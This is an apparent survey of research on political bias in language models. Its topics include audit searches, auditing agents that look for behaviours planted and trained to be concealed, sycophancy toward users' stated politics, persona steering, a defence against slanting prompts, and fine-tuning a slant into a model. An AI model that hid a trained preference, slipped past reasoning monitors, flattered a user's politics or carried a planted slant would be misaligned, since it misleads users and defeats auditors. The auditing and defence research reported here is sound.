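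The search flagged 52 biases across the three tasks, though many are the same bias tested in different ways. For 17 of them, the paper's confidence intervals include zero, which seems to contradict the significance tests. This is probably because the formula for the intervals treats the two versions as unrelated groups of applicants, which makes the intervals too wide for matched pairs.

The strict thresholds suppress borderline findings, so the models probably have more biases than the search found. The paper describes the effect sizes as lower bounds for the same reason, but the thresholds don't make the reported sizes too low. Some are probably too high, because a weak effect is most likely to pass a strict test when chance has inflated it.

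The preference for Spanish speakers appeared in QwQ-32B, although the job description mentioned no language. To test whether any second language would help, the researchers tried Spanish, French, German and Mandarin on four other models. Adding Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5.0 points. The effects of French and German ranged from −2.5 to +2.0 points, and those of Mandarin from 0 to 5.5. This suggests that part of the effect comes from ethnic associations rather than language skills. The evidence is weak, however, because there were only 200 pairs per language and model, and none of the effects remained statistically significant after correction.

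### What the search leaves out

The results exclude any bias that a model cites in its reasoning, however large. In a follow-up on hiring, good English raised acceptance by 21.5 points, far more than anything in the table, but it was excluded because it was cited in the reasoning 79% of the time. Living near the job had a 20-point effect and was excluded for the same reason.

A model can be biased even if the search finds no unverbalized biases. Grok had none in admissions, mainly because its reasoning discussed applicants' backgrounds so freely. One race-related concept came up in 67.5% of its ordinary answers, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's. Grok once inferred from an applicant's first name that she probably belonged to an underrepresented minority, and wrote that this "adds diversity value". Such openness makes a bias easier for an auditor to spot, but the bias can still harm applicants.

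To test whether the search can find known biases, the researchers instructed Gemma 3 27B to favour certain loan applicants. In 40 cases the instructions also told the model to hide this preference. The search found 34 of these biases and got the direction right each time. It missed the other six because the grader that reads the reasoning mistook related terms for the concept itself. In another 40 cases the instructions told the model to state its preference openly, and the search correctly discarded all of them.

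These are good results, but the planted concepts came from the search's own earlier proposals. The experiment therefore tests whether the search can confirm a bias that o3 has already proposed, not whether o3 would propose it in the first place. Biases that o3 never proposes go untested, which is a milder form of the problem with fixed lists. Researchers can add concepts by hand, and running the search more than once also helps. In five runs on loans with one Gemma model, the search found a sex bias every time but a preference for ethnic minorities only twice.

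Arcuschin and colleagues also adapted the method to politics. They asked GPT-3.5 to agree or disagree with statements from the Political Compass Test, with and without an instruction to answer as a Democrat or a Republican. When they also told it to hide this identity, answering as a Republican raised agreement by 23.4 points and answering as a Democrat raised it by 14.5. The researchers take this as indirect support for the view that the model already leaned Democratic. The evidence is weak because agreement on this test is not left-wing or right-wing in itself, and the difference between the two personas was not significant.

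The hiding instruction had a clearer effect. It stopped the model's reasoning from mentioning the assigned identity, which it otherwise did in 18% to 89% of the relevant answers, depending on the persona. Yet the personas changed the answers at least as much as they did without the instruction. Reading a model's reasoning is therefore a poor way to find out whether someone has told it to take a side.

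### Which words in a prompt produce slant

A company may instead want to know why one particular prompt keeps producing slanted text. In *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) look for the words in such a prompt that cause the slant. They had two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 1B, write news articles from headlines, and used a separate classifier to label each article as left, centre or right. They studied headlines that mostly led to right-leaning articles, but the method would work equally well for left-leaning ones.

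For each headline, the software generates 10 articles and counts how many lean right. It then replaces one word with underscores, generates 10 more articles and counts again. If fewer than five now lean right, that word is an explanation for the lean. After trying each word, the software tries combinations of the remaining words, smallest first, and skips any that contain an explanation already found.

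One headline reported that RFK Jr. had challenged Trump to a debate, and 8 of the 10 articles OLMo wrote for it leaned right. Masking "Trump" reduced this to 0, as one might expect, but masking "to" reduced it to 1. The gap may have changed how the headline read. Other results of this kind may be noise, since 10 articles is a small sample. If a headline produces right-leaning articles 60% of the time and masking a word has no effect, a new batch of 10 will still contain fewer than five about 17% of the time. Testing every word in a ten-word headline would then wrongly identify one or two words, on average, as causes of the lean.

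Results from many headlines are more convincing. Goethals and colleagues identified the 20 words that appeared in explanations most often relative to their frequency in the headlines, and tested them on headlines they had not analysed before. The classifier labelled 49.8% of OLMo's articles as right-leaning for the 100 headlines richest in these words, compared with 38.3% for 100 random headlines. When the researchers replaced the words with synonyms, such as "legal case" for "lawsuit" and "Israeli prime minister" for "Netanyahu", the share fell to 31.4%. So describing the same event in different words can change how the classifier labels the resulting article. The articles may not have become less slanted, though, because the classifier may itself react to words like "Netanyahu".

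The method can't explain a slant that is present regardless of the wording. If a model leans left on every version of a question, masking words doesn't remove the lean, and the software finds no explanation. Goethals and colleagues point out that this result suggests the slant comes from the model rather than the prompt. The method is therefore better suited to fixing a badly worded prompt than to explaining the general left lean found with questionnaires.

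### Agents that investigate a model

The searches described so far follow a fixed procedure. An auditing agent, by contrast, is a language model that questions another model and chooses each new question based on the previous answers. Anthropic's Petri, for example, tests a model through long conversations with simulated users and flags behaviour that looks concerning.

It is hard to measure how well such agents work on ordinary models, because nobody knows which biases those models have. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore planted hidden behaviours in 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They trained each version to have one of 14 behaviours, and then trained it not to admit it. Two of the behaviours are political: scepticism about AI regulation when discussing specific laws, and a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions.

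The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated one model at a time and then submitted ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs using only ordinary chat, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. With this tool, a helper model writes varied text openings, and the tested model continues them as plain text rather than answering as an assistant. On the models that were hardest to audit, the success rate averaged 22.2% across all tools.

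For one of the models trained to oppose AI regulation, the agent found the bias in only 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat, but in 15 with the best tools. It found the bias in 8 runs with a tool that picks out patterns of activity inside the model, because some of those patterns were related to AI governance and prompted it to ask about AI policy. The agent could investigate a political bias well enough once it knew the topic. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude more generally that coming up with the right hypothesis is harder than checking it. In another case, Petri's summaries described a model that became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, but the agent mistook this for excessive agreement with the user.

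Petri's summaries also lowered the overall success rate slightly, to 30.9%. Petri had started from 106 standard instructions, many of them about sabotage, and the agent spent much of its time following up on those ideas. Even an open-ended search depends on what its designers expected to find. Biases in real models may be even harder to find, since training a model on one narrow behaviour tends to leave unusually clear traces.

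### Making a planted preference easier to see

Some preferences appear only when the relevant subject comes up. Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026), in *Distill to Detect*, planted two harmless preferences, for owls and for Fanta, in Llama 3.2 3B. They instructed one copy of the model, for example, to always name the owl as its favourite animal. They then trained a second copy, without the instruction, to match the first copy's word probabilities on unrelated subjects. The second copy picked up the preference although the training text never mentioned it.

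Their detection method compares the suspected model with the original. Even on unrelated prompts, the two give slightly different probabilities to each possible next word. The researchers attach a small trainable add-on to the original and adjust it until its probabilities resemble the suspect's. If p(w) is the suspect's probability for a word w, and q(w) that of the original with the add-on, training minimizes the average of

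Σ p(w) log [p(w) / q(w)]

over 5,000 ordinary prompts. The sum is 0 when the probabilities are identical. The add-on is too small to copy every difference, so it mostly learns the strongest consistent one. With the owl preference, the eight strongest components of the difference contained 86% of the preference but only 51% of the total change. The original model with its add-on then expresses the preference more openly than the suspect did, and an ordinary auditing agent can find it more easily.

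Talaei and colleagues told Petri to look for preferences and ran it 30 times on each model. The small add-on raised Petri's success rate from 37% to 70% for owls and from 33% to 100% for Fanta. Larger add-ons also learned the preferences, but they had enough capacity to copy the suspect model's silence on other subjects too. With one of them, Petri's success rate was only 10% for owls and 47% for Fanta. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a Qwen model, the small add-on raised the rate from 12% to 40% for owls and from 8% to 47% for Fanta.

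Most outsiders can't use this method because they can only chat with a company's assistant, and the method requires the original model and the suspect model's word probabilities. The planted preferences were also unusually convenient test cases, since each amounts to favouring one word. Talaei and colleagues leave political framing for future work because they expect it to consist of many small differences spread across topics, which a small add-on might not capture.

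## How prompts change a model's stated views

The prompt alone can change the political views a model expresses. Its answer can depend on the user's choice of words, a detail about the user, the language of the question or a line in the system prompt. Some of these changes are accidental, since a user who writes "illegal immigrants" is rarely trying to influence the reply. Others are deliberate, as when a business tells its assistant to argue like a conservative. *Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to move its answer towards what the user seems to believe or want. *Steerability* is how far, and in which directions, someone can deliberately move a model's stance.

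### Loaded words and loaded questions

*Framing the Narrative* introduces the POLI-SHIFT test, which covers three kinds of cue: politically loaded terms, assumptions built into a question, and facts about the user. The researchers ran it on seven open-weight models, which anyone can download, and three closed ones. The questions concern ten disputed topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. For the first two kinds of cue, models gave both multiple-choice answers and written answers of up to 50 words, which AI graders placed on the same five-point scale. Each topic has a "pro side" that liberals usually take, such as support for immigration.

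To test loaded terms, the researchers wrote pairs of questions that differ only in the terms. The study gives "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants" as an example, but the statement and scores here are invented. Suppose a model agrees that "undocumented migrants should get free hospital care", which scores 4, but disagrees when the term is "illegal immigrants", which scores 2. The effect is 4 − 2 = 2 points. The pair also counts as a reversal because the scores are on opposite sides of the midpoint, 3. Scores of 5 and 4 would give an effect of 1 point and no reversal.

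Across all ten models, loaded terms had an average effect of 0.74 points. They reversed the answer in 16.9% of pairs for open-weight models and 4.2% for closed ones, but the closed models varied widely. In multiple choice, GPT-6 Luna reversed its answer in 20.9% of pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in at most 0.9%. Loaded terms had the least effect on answers about immigration, at 0.28 points, compared with 1.10 for the war in Gaza.

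The paired terms are not always synonyms. One pair about British military aid replaces "Russia's unprovoked invasion" with "Russia's special military operation". Both versions are about the same aid, but the first includes the claim that nobody provoked Russia, which is a reason to support the aid. The researchers therefore describe the result as sensitivity to loaded language rather than to a change of label alone.

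Loaded premises had a larger average effect, 1.14 points. The table shows the gap between pro-side and anti-side wording for both kinds of cue.

| | Terms, multiple choice | Terms, written answer | Premises, multiple choice | Premises, written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models (average) | 1.10 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 1.68 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 1.01 | 0.36 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.71 | 1.18 |
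| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 1.79 |

The results for premises are harder to interpret. In the written version, one question asks how immigrants contribute more in taxes than they receive in benefits, and another asks how immigration depresses wages. A model that simply explains what the user asked about will give arguments for a different side each time.

The multiple-choice version has another problem. Let P be a model's average agreement with the pro-side statements and A its average agreement with the anti-side ones, both from 1 to 5. Disagreeing with an anti-side statement counts as a pro-side answer, so the researchers reverse the second score:

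effect = P − (6 − A) = P + A − 6

For the open-weight models, P was 4.29 and A was 2.47, which gives an effect of 0.76. But even a slight tendency to agree with statements in general raises P + A above 6, which is enough to produce an effect. The researchers found that the open-weight models agreed with both sets of statements in 19.9% of the combinations of topic and country, and that these combinations account for 38% of the effect. The results for loaded terms don't have this problem, so they are better evidence that wording changes a model's stance.

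### Who is asking

POLI-SHIFT also put a short biography of the user before ordinary survey questions, using 2,700 profiles that combined political ideology, race, gender, age and education. Changing "liberal" to "conservative" moved the average answer by 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.83 to 1.48 for the open-weight models. The other four attributes had very small effects. The models therefore responded much more to what users said about their politics than to stereotypes about how, say, older people vote. Gemini is missing from this comparison because it gave usable answers to only 59% of the prompts. It also treated users unequally by failing to answer conservatives more often than liberals.

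The pattern also appears outside English-speaking countries. *Framing the Narrative* (Soares et al., 2026) tested a large set of models on Brazilian politics and found that they moved towards the left- or right-wing ideology that users declared.

This is a problem for questionnaires that measure slant, because the model may be adapting its answers to the researcher. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models the 500 Pew survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. When the models had no information about the asker, their answers were closer to the Democrats' on 70% to 77% of questions. When the question began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", the share fell to 14% to 43%. When it began with "progressive Democrat" instead, the share rose to 85% to 93%.

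Törnberg and Schimmel calculate that the models shifted eight times as far to the right as to the left, based on the Wasserstein distance between the models' answers and each party's. The imbalance is smaller in percentage points, with rightward shifts of 28 to 62 points and leftward shifts of 10 to 17. Some imbalance is unavoidable, since a model that starts at 77% can rise by only 23 points.

Researchers suggest that models assume an ordinary questionnaire comes from an academic who wants liberal answers. When the researchers asked models which option the asker wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic one 75% of the time if the asker gave no identity, 87% if the asker was identified as progressive, and 19% if identified as conservative. When asked to describe the likely asker, the models nearly always described a researcher, pollster or academic.

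On the 30 most partisan questions, introducing the asker as a retiree, a student or an ordinary American moved the models' answers by at most 0.035 on the distance scale, compared with 0.47 for a conservative Republican. This suggests that the left lean does not come mainly from models' assumptions about who is asking, and that most of it would probably remain for users who reveal nothing about their politics.

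The conservative cue is also ambiguous, because a model could take it as an instruction to answer *as* a conservative Republican. Törnberg and Schimmel reply that models with firm views should have resisted such an instruction, yet the models furthest to the left moved furthest to the right, with a correlation of 0.80. This reply isn't convincing, because a model playing a conservative would end up in roughly the same place wherever it started, which would produce the same correlation. Törnberg and Schimmel do accept that some instruction-following almost certainly contributes to the shift.

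### A label or an opinion

People can reveal their politics by naming a group they belong to or by stating an opinion. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) tested the two separately. The researchers had 13 models comment on short invented news items that contained evidence for both sides. Some prompts described the user as one of nine political types defined by Pew, and others added a first-person opinion with no label. AI graders scored each comment from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

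The models that reacted most to labels tended to react least to opinions. For Llama 3.3 70B, the gap between the rightward and leftward pull was 4.6 points with labels and 10.3 with opinions. Kimi K2.5 had a gap of 15.8 points with labels but moved away from stated opinions by 5.2 points. A sycophancy test that used only opinions would therefore miss most of Kimi's sycophancy.

When a prompt both described the user's politics and included an opinion from the user, the models' answers shifted less than the sum of the shifts each cue produced alone. Sometimes the answers moved towards the views typical of people who fit the description, even when the user had expressed the opposite view. When the prompt described the user as a committed conservative but the user expressed a left-leaning opinion, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B both moved right by almost 7 points.

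Adaptation to a label is also harder to notice. Graders found that 18% of comments treated one position as the only defensible one when the prompt contained no cue, compared with 38% when it included an opinion and 30% when it included a label.

The sizes of these effects are uncertain. The instructions told models that they were writing for this particular user, which may have encouraged them to tailor the comment. When people rated 100 of the comments, their scores correlated with the graders' at only 0.63.

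### The language of the question

Earlier evidence from *Clash of Languages* suggested that the prompt's language can matter more than the choice of model. Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, examined this for the United States and China. They took 30 issues about China from American news and 30 about the United States from Chinese news. They combined these with 100 writing requests, three framings and two languages to produce 36,000 prompts for each of four models. An AI grader labelled each text's stance on the issue.

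The table subtracts the percentage of critical texts from the percentage of supportive ones, so a positive number means that more texts were supportive.

| Model | China issues, in English | China issues, in Chinese | US issues, in English | US issues, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | −22.2 | +13.4 | +11.6 | +19.0 |
| Llama 3.3 | −27.8 | −10.6 | +3.1 | +8.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | −18.0 | +23.2 | −5.5 | −13.6 |
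| Qwen 3 | −14.3 | +28.2 | −5.8 | −16.1 |

On China issues, all four models became more supportive when the request was in Chinese. GPT-4o mini, an American model, was more supportive in Chinese than either Chinese model was in English. On US issues, requests in Chinese made the two American models slightly more supportive and the two Chinese models more critical. Overall, language had the larger effect by a small margin.

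Supporting an issue does not always mean supporting the country. For example, the US issues include cooperation between China and Russia against the United States. Comparing the two languages is safer than comparing the two sets of issues, because the list of issues was the same in both languages.

Lim and Röttger suggest that a model prompted in Chinese may draw more on Chinese texts in its training data, which more often reflect Chinese views. Regulation may add to the difference between American and Chinese models. CEIAS, a think tank, reports in *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* that Chinese developers must register public AI services with the state and keep a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords. *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China* reports that, when asked 145 political questions, models from China refused more often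 than foreign models and gave shorter, less accurate answers. The gap narrowed on less sensitive questions, so differences in technology can't fully explain it. *Do language models favor their home countries?* found that DeepSeek favours China, but not uniformly, as it also rates some Western leaders highly.

Territorial disputes show the effect of language most clearly. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 24 issues, including Tibet, Crimea and Kashmir. In the dispute over Aegean islands, GPT-4o mini supported Greece when asked in Greek and Turkey when asked in Turkish. On issues between countries with different languages, the models reversed their stance between the two languages in 36.7% of cases.

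Alali and colleagues also tried a short argument for the opposite side, short arguments for both sides, and a reversed question. The stance stayed the same under every method in 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue. In the seven models that could answer translated questions, translation changed the most stances, 30 of 126 (24%), compared with 27 of 168 (16%) for an opposing argument. Translation had fewer cases because only 18 issues were suitable for it. Its rate is a little inflated because the researchers tried two languages on seven of the issues and counted a change in either.

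Some of the counted changes in stance are probably noise. The models were run at a high randomness setting, and every model contradicted itself at least once when the researchers only reworded a direct question. Mistral 7B did so on 11 issues. It also changed its stance on the most issues, 19 of the 24 under at least one method, while Grok 3 mini changed on five.

### Arguing with the model

A brief argument can reverse a model's answer. When asked whether demands for democracy triggered the Arab Spring, GPT-5 answered that they were the main cause. After Alali and colleagues added a brief counterargument, it answered that they were not. Changing an answer in response to a good argument can be reasonable, but this change looks more like deference than learning. The second answer mentioned unemployment, corruption and police brutality, which are well-known explanations that GPT-5 could have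 taken into account the first time.

None of the four methods changed any model's stated view that Palestinians are oppressed or that the blockade of Qatar was unjustified. DeepSeek's answers on Tibet, the South China Sea and artificial islands also continued to support China under all four. Two of the methods changed its stated position on the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang.

Real users can keep arguing after a model's first reply. Fu and colleagues cite Hong and colleagues (2025), who measured how often models switch sides over several turns of open-ended conversation. Fu's team thinks its own single-turn results probably understate the sycophancy of models in real use, since a model can give way a little at each turn. That is plausible, but a longer conversation also lets users correct a model's wrong guess about their politics.

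### Telling a model to take a side

*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* examines the use of personas to deliberately steer models' stated views. Seven open-weight models took the Political Compass Test as each of 200,000 invented people, such as a Sri Lankan athletics coach or a historian from Ankara. These descriptions had no added political label, and most of the results fell in the left-libertarian quarter of the compass. Results covered 14% to 35% of the compass for the four small models, which have 7 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and 37% to 49% for the three large ones, which have 70 billion or more.

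The researchers then added "right-authoritarian" or "left-libertarian" to each description. The table shows how far the average coordinate moved in the two families with both a small and a large model. Positive numbers mean a move towards the economic right or the authoritarian end.

| Model | Right-authoritarian: economic | Right-authoritarian: social | Left-libertarian: economic | Left-libertarian: social |
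|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +4.52 | +3.71 | −0.74 | −0.95 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +4.67 | +7.18 | −1.02 | −1.90 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +1.59 | +1.36 | +2.83 | −0.40 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | +5.55 | +6.88 | −1.77 | −2.35 |

Every model moved right and towards the authoritarian end when told to, and the large models moved furthest. The models moved less towards the left-libertarian corner, at least partly because they started close to it. A left-leaning starting point also helps explain why a progressive user moved models less than a conservative one did in the study by Törnberg and Schimmel. These differences do not mean that right-wing views are generally easier for a model to express.

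Three of the four small models moved to the economic right when told to be left-libertarian. They may have responded less to "left" than to "libertarian", which in American politics usually refers to supporters of free markets. All the large models moved in the requested direction. Larger models therefore seem to follow political instructions more accurately, but two model families are too few to establish a general rule. The larger models' positions were not consistently more stable when the researchers reworded the instructions.

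According to *Framing the Narrative*, Bućan and colleagues (2026) argue that an audit should measure the range and direction of the positions a model can reach, as well as its default position. For example, the personas that Debevc and colleagues gave Gemma 3 12B moved it far to either side of the economic axis. An ordinary audit would give the same score to a model that had the same default but hardly moved, even though that model would be far less useful to someone who wanted a partisan chatbot.

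Fu and colleagues found that a fixed political persona in the system prompt had little effect on how sycophantic a model was. They gave five models a left-wing, centrist or right-wing persona. The personas changed the models' initial views, but explained at most 1.3% of the variation in how far a user's political label or opinion then shifted those views. A centrist assistant can therefore be just as sycophantic as a partisan one. They did not test an explicit instruction to disregard the user's politics, which might work better.

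### When adaptation helps the user

Some adaptation to the user is useful. People with different values can reasonably disagree about the same policy, and someone who explains their values may want advice that takes them into account. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* also treats a one-sided answer as neutral if the user asked for one. An assistant that gave everyone the same answer whatever they asked for would be less helpful and not obviously fairer.

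This defence works best when users have stated their own values and the question depends on values. It is weaker when the model has only a group label, such as "conservative", because individual conservatives often disagree with the typical conservative. It fails for questions of fact, such as whether demands for democracy triggered the Arab Spring, because the answer doesn't depend on who is asking or which argument they mentioned.

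Users also can't easily tell that a model has adapted, because they see only their own answer. The White House's neutrality principle allows partisan judgements that the user prompts or can readily see. Someone who mentions being a Republican has not clearly asked for a Republican answer, so it is unclear whether the principle allows this kind of adaptation. Companies may still have a commercial incentive to allow it, since Stray and colleagues found that people approve slightly more of answers that argue for their own side.

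*Framing the Narrative* did not compare chatbots with social media or partisan news, which also show people views they already hold, and its experiments did not measure whether the adapted answers changed anyone's mind. It is therefore too early to conclude that chatbots trap people in echo chambers.

### Making a model check its own summary

A company that wants neutral output can try to undo the effects of a slanted prompt while the model is answering, without retraining it. *Inference-Time Mitigation of Adversarial Political Bias in Large Language Models* (Panchagnula, Coburn and colleagues, 2026) tested such a defence on summaries of 100 videos of speeches in the US Congress, using five open models with at most 14 billion parameters. Some prompts asked for a liberal or conservative slant, and harsher ones told the model to ignore its earlier instructions. A larger model, Qwen 3 32B, graded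 each summary's neutrality from 1 (extremely biased) to 5 (unbiased).

The models' average neutrality score fell from 4.24 with a neutral prompt to 1.72 with a slanted one. Slanted prompts also reduced accuracy, with Llama 3 8B falling from 4.87 to about 1.9 on a separate five-point scale for sticking to the facts in the transcript. A 70-billion-parameter version of Llama also produced heavily slanted summaries, so using a larger model did little to prevent the slant.

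The defence against the harsher prompts has three steps. The model first writes a summary, which may be slanted. It then reviews the summary for loaded language, partisan framing and agreement with the user's slant. Finally, it rewrites the summary using the review and the original transcript. This raised average neutrality from 2.47 in the first draft to 4.49 in the final version. When the researchers also told the model to set out the arguments on both sides before drafting, the final score was 4.56.

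The paper's headline improvement, from 2.14 to 4.56, is misleading. The individual model scores it lists average 1.72, not 2.14, and they come from the milder prompts, while 4.56 comes from the harsher ones. The rise from 2.47 to 4.49 is a fairer measure because it compares drafts and final versions under the same attack.

It is still a large improvement, but no human readers checked the summaries, and a grader may reward cautious wording even if important arguments are missing. The method also requires the model to produce three texts instead of one. It works best for tasks like summarizing a speech, where the summary can be checked against the transcript. Answers about abortion or taxes often have no such source. A company can use the defence to stop users from slanting its product, but users remain unprotected if the company itself wants the slant, because it can leave out the review.

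## How training changes a model's political leaning

Training changes the model itself and so affects every later conversation, unlike a prompt, which affects answers only while it is in use. Comparing a model before and after a stage of training can show where the usual left lean comes from. Researchers have also deliberately trained models to have a slant, and have tried to train slant out of them.

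### Before and after a model becomes an assistant

Aldahoul and colleagues gave their voter survey to the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models: Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They asked each question ten times, half of them with the options in reverse order, and used the most common answer. On the 2022 questions, the average strong Democrat scores −3.06 and the average strong Republican about +4.2. Two of the base models scored within about a point of voters who favour neither party, while the instruction-tuned versions all scored around −2.75. Qwen moved 3.4 points to the left and Falcon 2.9. Llama moved only 1.0, because its base version already scored −1.73. On the 2024 questions, the shifts were 3.0, 2.4 and 1.6 points.

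The researchers found that the base models gave a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers, while the tuned versions were as one-sided as strong partisans. They conclude that instruction tuning introduces or greatly amplifies the political lean, and that the pretraining text is not its main source.

That second finding could have another explanation, because a model whose answers depend little on the questions will also give an even mix of answers and land near the centre, as the smallest Gemma model did in the study by Debevc and colleagues. Aldahoul and colleagues ruled out the possibility that the base models were choosing options by position, since they mostly gave the same answer when the options were swapped. But a model that agreed with almost every proposal would also pass this check, and it would look moderate if the survey contained both liberal and conservative proposals.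 Tuning may therefore have partly revealed a lean that the base models' answers were too erratic to show. The comparison also treats tuning as a single step, so it can't show whether the example answers or the preference ratings caused the shift.

### What a base model picks up from its text

Base models don't have one consistent political voice. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, gave the base version of Llama 3.1 8B unfinished sentences to complete. It continued "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege", and "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people". Each opening probably resembles text written by people with a particular view. An average near the centre can therefore hide strong slants in both directions.

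In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued pretraining two small early models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from either news sites or Reddit. They then gave the models the Political Compass Test and found that their scores generally moved in the direction of the text. In the most extreme case, left-leaning Reddit posts moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03, but most shifts were much smaller. On average, Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points and news text changed it by 0.64.

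Neither model was an assistant. RoBERTa fills in missing words, so the researchers had it complete "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "oppose". The experiment shows that partisan text can shift a model's political leaning, but not that the ordinary mixture of books and web pages makes today's assistants lean left.

### Reward models and the truth

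People can't rate every answer an assistant writes during training, so developers often train a reward model to predict human ratings. The reward model then scores the assistant's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If the reward model gives higher scores to left-leaning answers, the assistant's answers will become more left-leaning.

*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) used 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements on the same topics to test three public reward models trained on ordinary human preferences. All three gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

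The researchers then trained their own reward models to prefer true statements to false ones. They combined three sizes of base model with four collections of facts, such as science questions and claims from Wikipedia, and removed the few political examples they found. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the reward models preferred the left-leaning statements, and larger models usually did so more strongly.

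The results by topic do not fit well with the idea that the left-leaning statements were simply more accurate. The table combines the paper's overall estimate of the lean with its adjustment for each topic. Negative numbers mean that left-leaning statements scored higher. The two columns use different scales, so numbers are comparable only within a column.

| Topic | Trained on human preferences | Trained on facts |
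|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Renewable energy | −0.86 | −0.11 |
| Labour unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

The models trained on facts leaned left more than three times as strongly on labour unions as on climate change, although far more of the climate dispute is about settled facts. They preferred the right-leaning statements on the death penalty, which is largely a question of values.

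Fulay and colleagues also checked whether the models had merely learned a writing style common to true statements and left-leaning ones. A simple model based only on short word sequences reproduced the lean for one of the four collections, but not clearly for the others. GPT-3.5 wrote all the political statements and may have made the left-leaning ones sound more reasonable, which could also explain the lean. The researchers warn about the risks of generated data and do not settle on a cause.

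In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) similarly found that larger models leaned further towards left-wing parties on a German questionnaire that matches voters to parties. This may be partly because larger models answer less erratically.

### Does alignment have to lean left?

Thilo Hagendorff of the University of Stuttgart argues in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* that models lean left because developers align them, which means training them to be helpful, harmless and honest. Developers interpret harmlessness as avoiding hate speech, discrimination and exclusion, which are mostly liberal concerns. Their guidelines don't tell models to honour authority, loyalty or sacred traditions, which matter more to conservatives. Honesty requires a model to follow the best evidence, and Hagendorff says some false beliefs, such as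 denial of climate change, are more common on the far right. He concludes that a model trained to be harmless and honest must lean left, and that researchers who call this lean a problem are in effect arguing against alignment.

The claim about honesty relies partly on the study by Fulay and colleagues, but that study gives it only limited support. Training on facts usually made models lean left, but the lean was not concentrated on the topics with the clearest facts, and it reversed on taxes and the death penalty.

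Harmlessness doesn't settle most political disputes either, because the two sides disagree about what counts as harm. Opponents of abortion believe it harms the unborn child, and supporters of legal abortion believe that banning it harms women. Hagendorff also concedes that a "right-wing alignment" could include values such as community, authority and sacredness. If so, the lean comes from the guidelines developers currently write, and different guidelines could produce a different lean.

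Hagendorff adds evidence that liberals score higher on openness and reflective thinking, and that left-led governments tend to have less inequality and better public health. Even if these averages are right, they are little help in determining which answer to a particular policy question is correct or what a model learns from being told to avoid harm.

Not every assistant fits the prediction that aligned models lean left. Phan and colleagues had models choose between pairs of US policy proposals, then placed the models on a scale with simulated politicians, where Joe Biden scores −9.4 and Donald Trump +9.7. GPT-5.5 scored −8.0, Claude Opus 4.7 −5.0 and Grok 4.3 +3.0. Hagendorff's paper describes the effort to make Grok "anti-woke" as being at odds with alignment, so Hagendorff could reply that Grok isn't properly aligned. But if a model counts as aligned only when it leans left, the claim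 is true by definition and doesn't predict how a model will lean.

Grok does not decisively refute Hagendorff's claim, because the politicians' preferences it was compared with were simulated by another language model. In the voter survey by Aldahoul and colleagues, every model, including the Grok models, was on the Democratic side. Still, models from companies that all say they want safety and honesty differ by several points. It is plausible, as a more modest version of the claim, that the guidelines most companies use today probably push models to the left unless someone corrects for it.

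The conclusion about critics is weaker, because someone can want a model to be truthful about climate change and still object when it criticizes one side fully and the other guardedly.

### Teaching a model a slant

It takes surprisingly little data to give a model a political slant on purpose. In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write short left- and right-leaning answers to about 6,000 questions on six topics, including race, immigration and science. The answers did not name a political side. They then trained Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 on about 1,000 answers on a single topic, all with the same leaning. GPT-4 labelled each model's answers after training as left (−1), neutral (0) or right (+1), and the model's score was the average of these labels.

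Both models moved in the intended direction on most topics, including topics they had not been trained on. For example, after training on right-leaning answers about race, GPT-3.5 also leaned strongly right on science. On some topics, scores moved by nearly the maximum of 2 points. GPT-3.5 moved further than the smaller Llama model.

Training Llama on just 100 left-leaning answers about gender and sexuality moved its scores on race and the economy close to −1. Its immigration score, which had been fairly neutral, fell to about −0.7. The same number of right-leaning answers moved it well to the right on race and the economy but hardly at all on immigration. The model still shifted substantially when the researchers mixed 1,000 slanted answers, about 2% of the data, with 52,000 ordinary training examples. The ordinary examples alone moved it somewhat to the left, which fits the finding that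 instruction tuning adds to the leftward lean.

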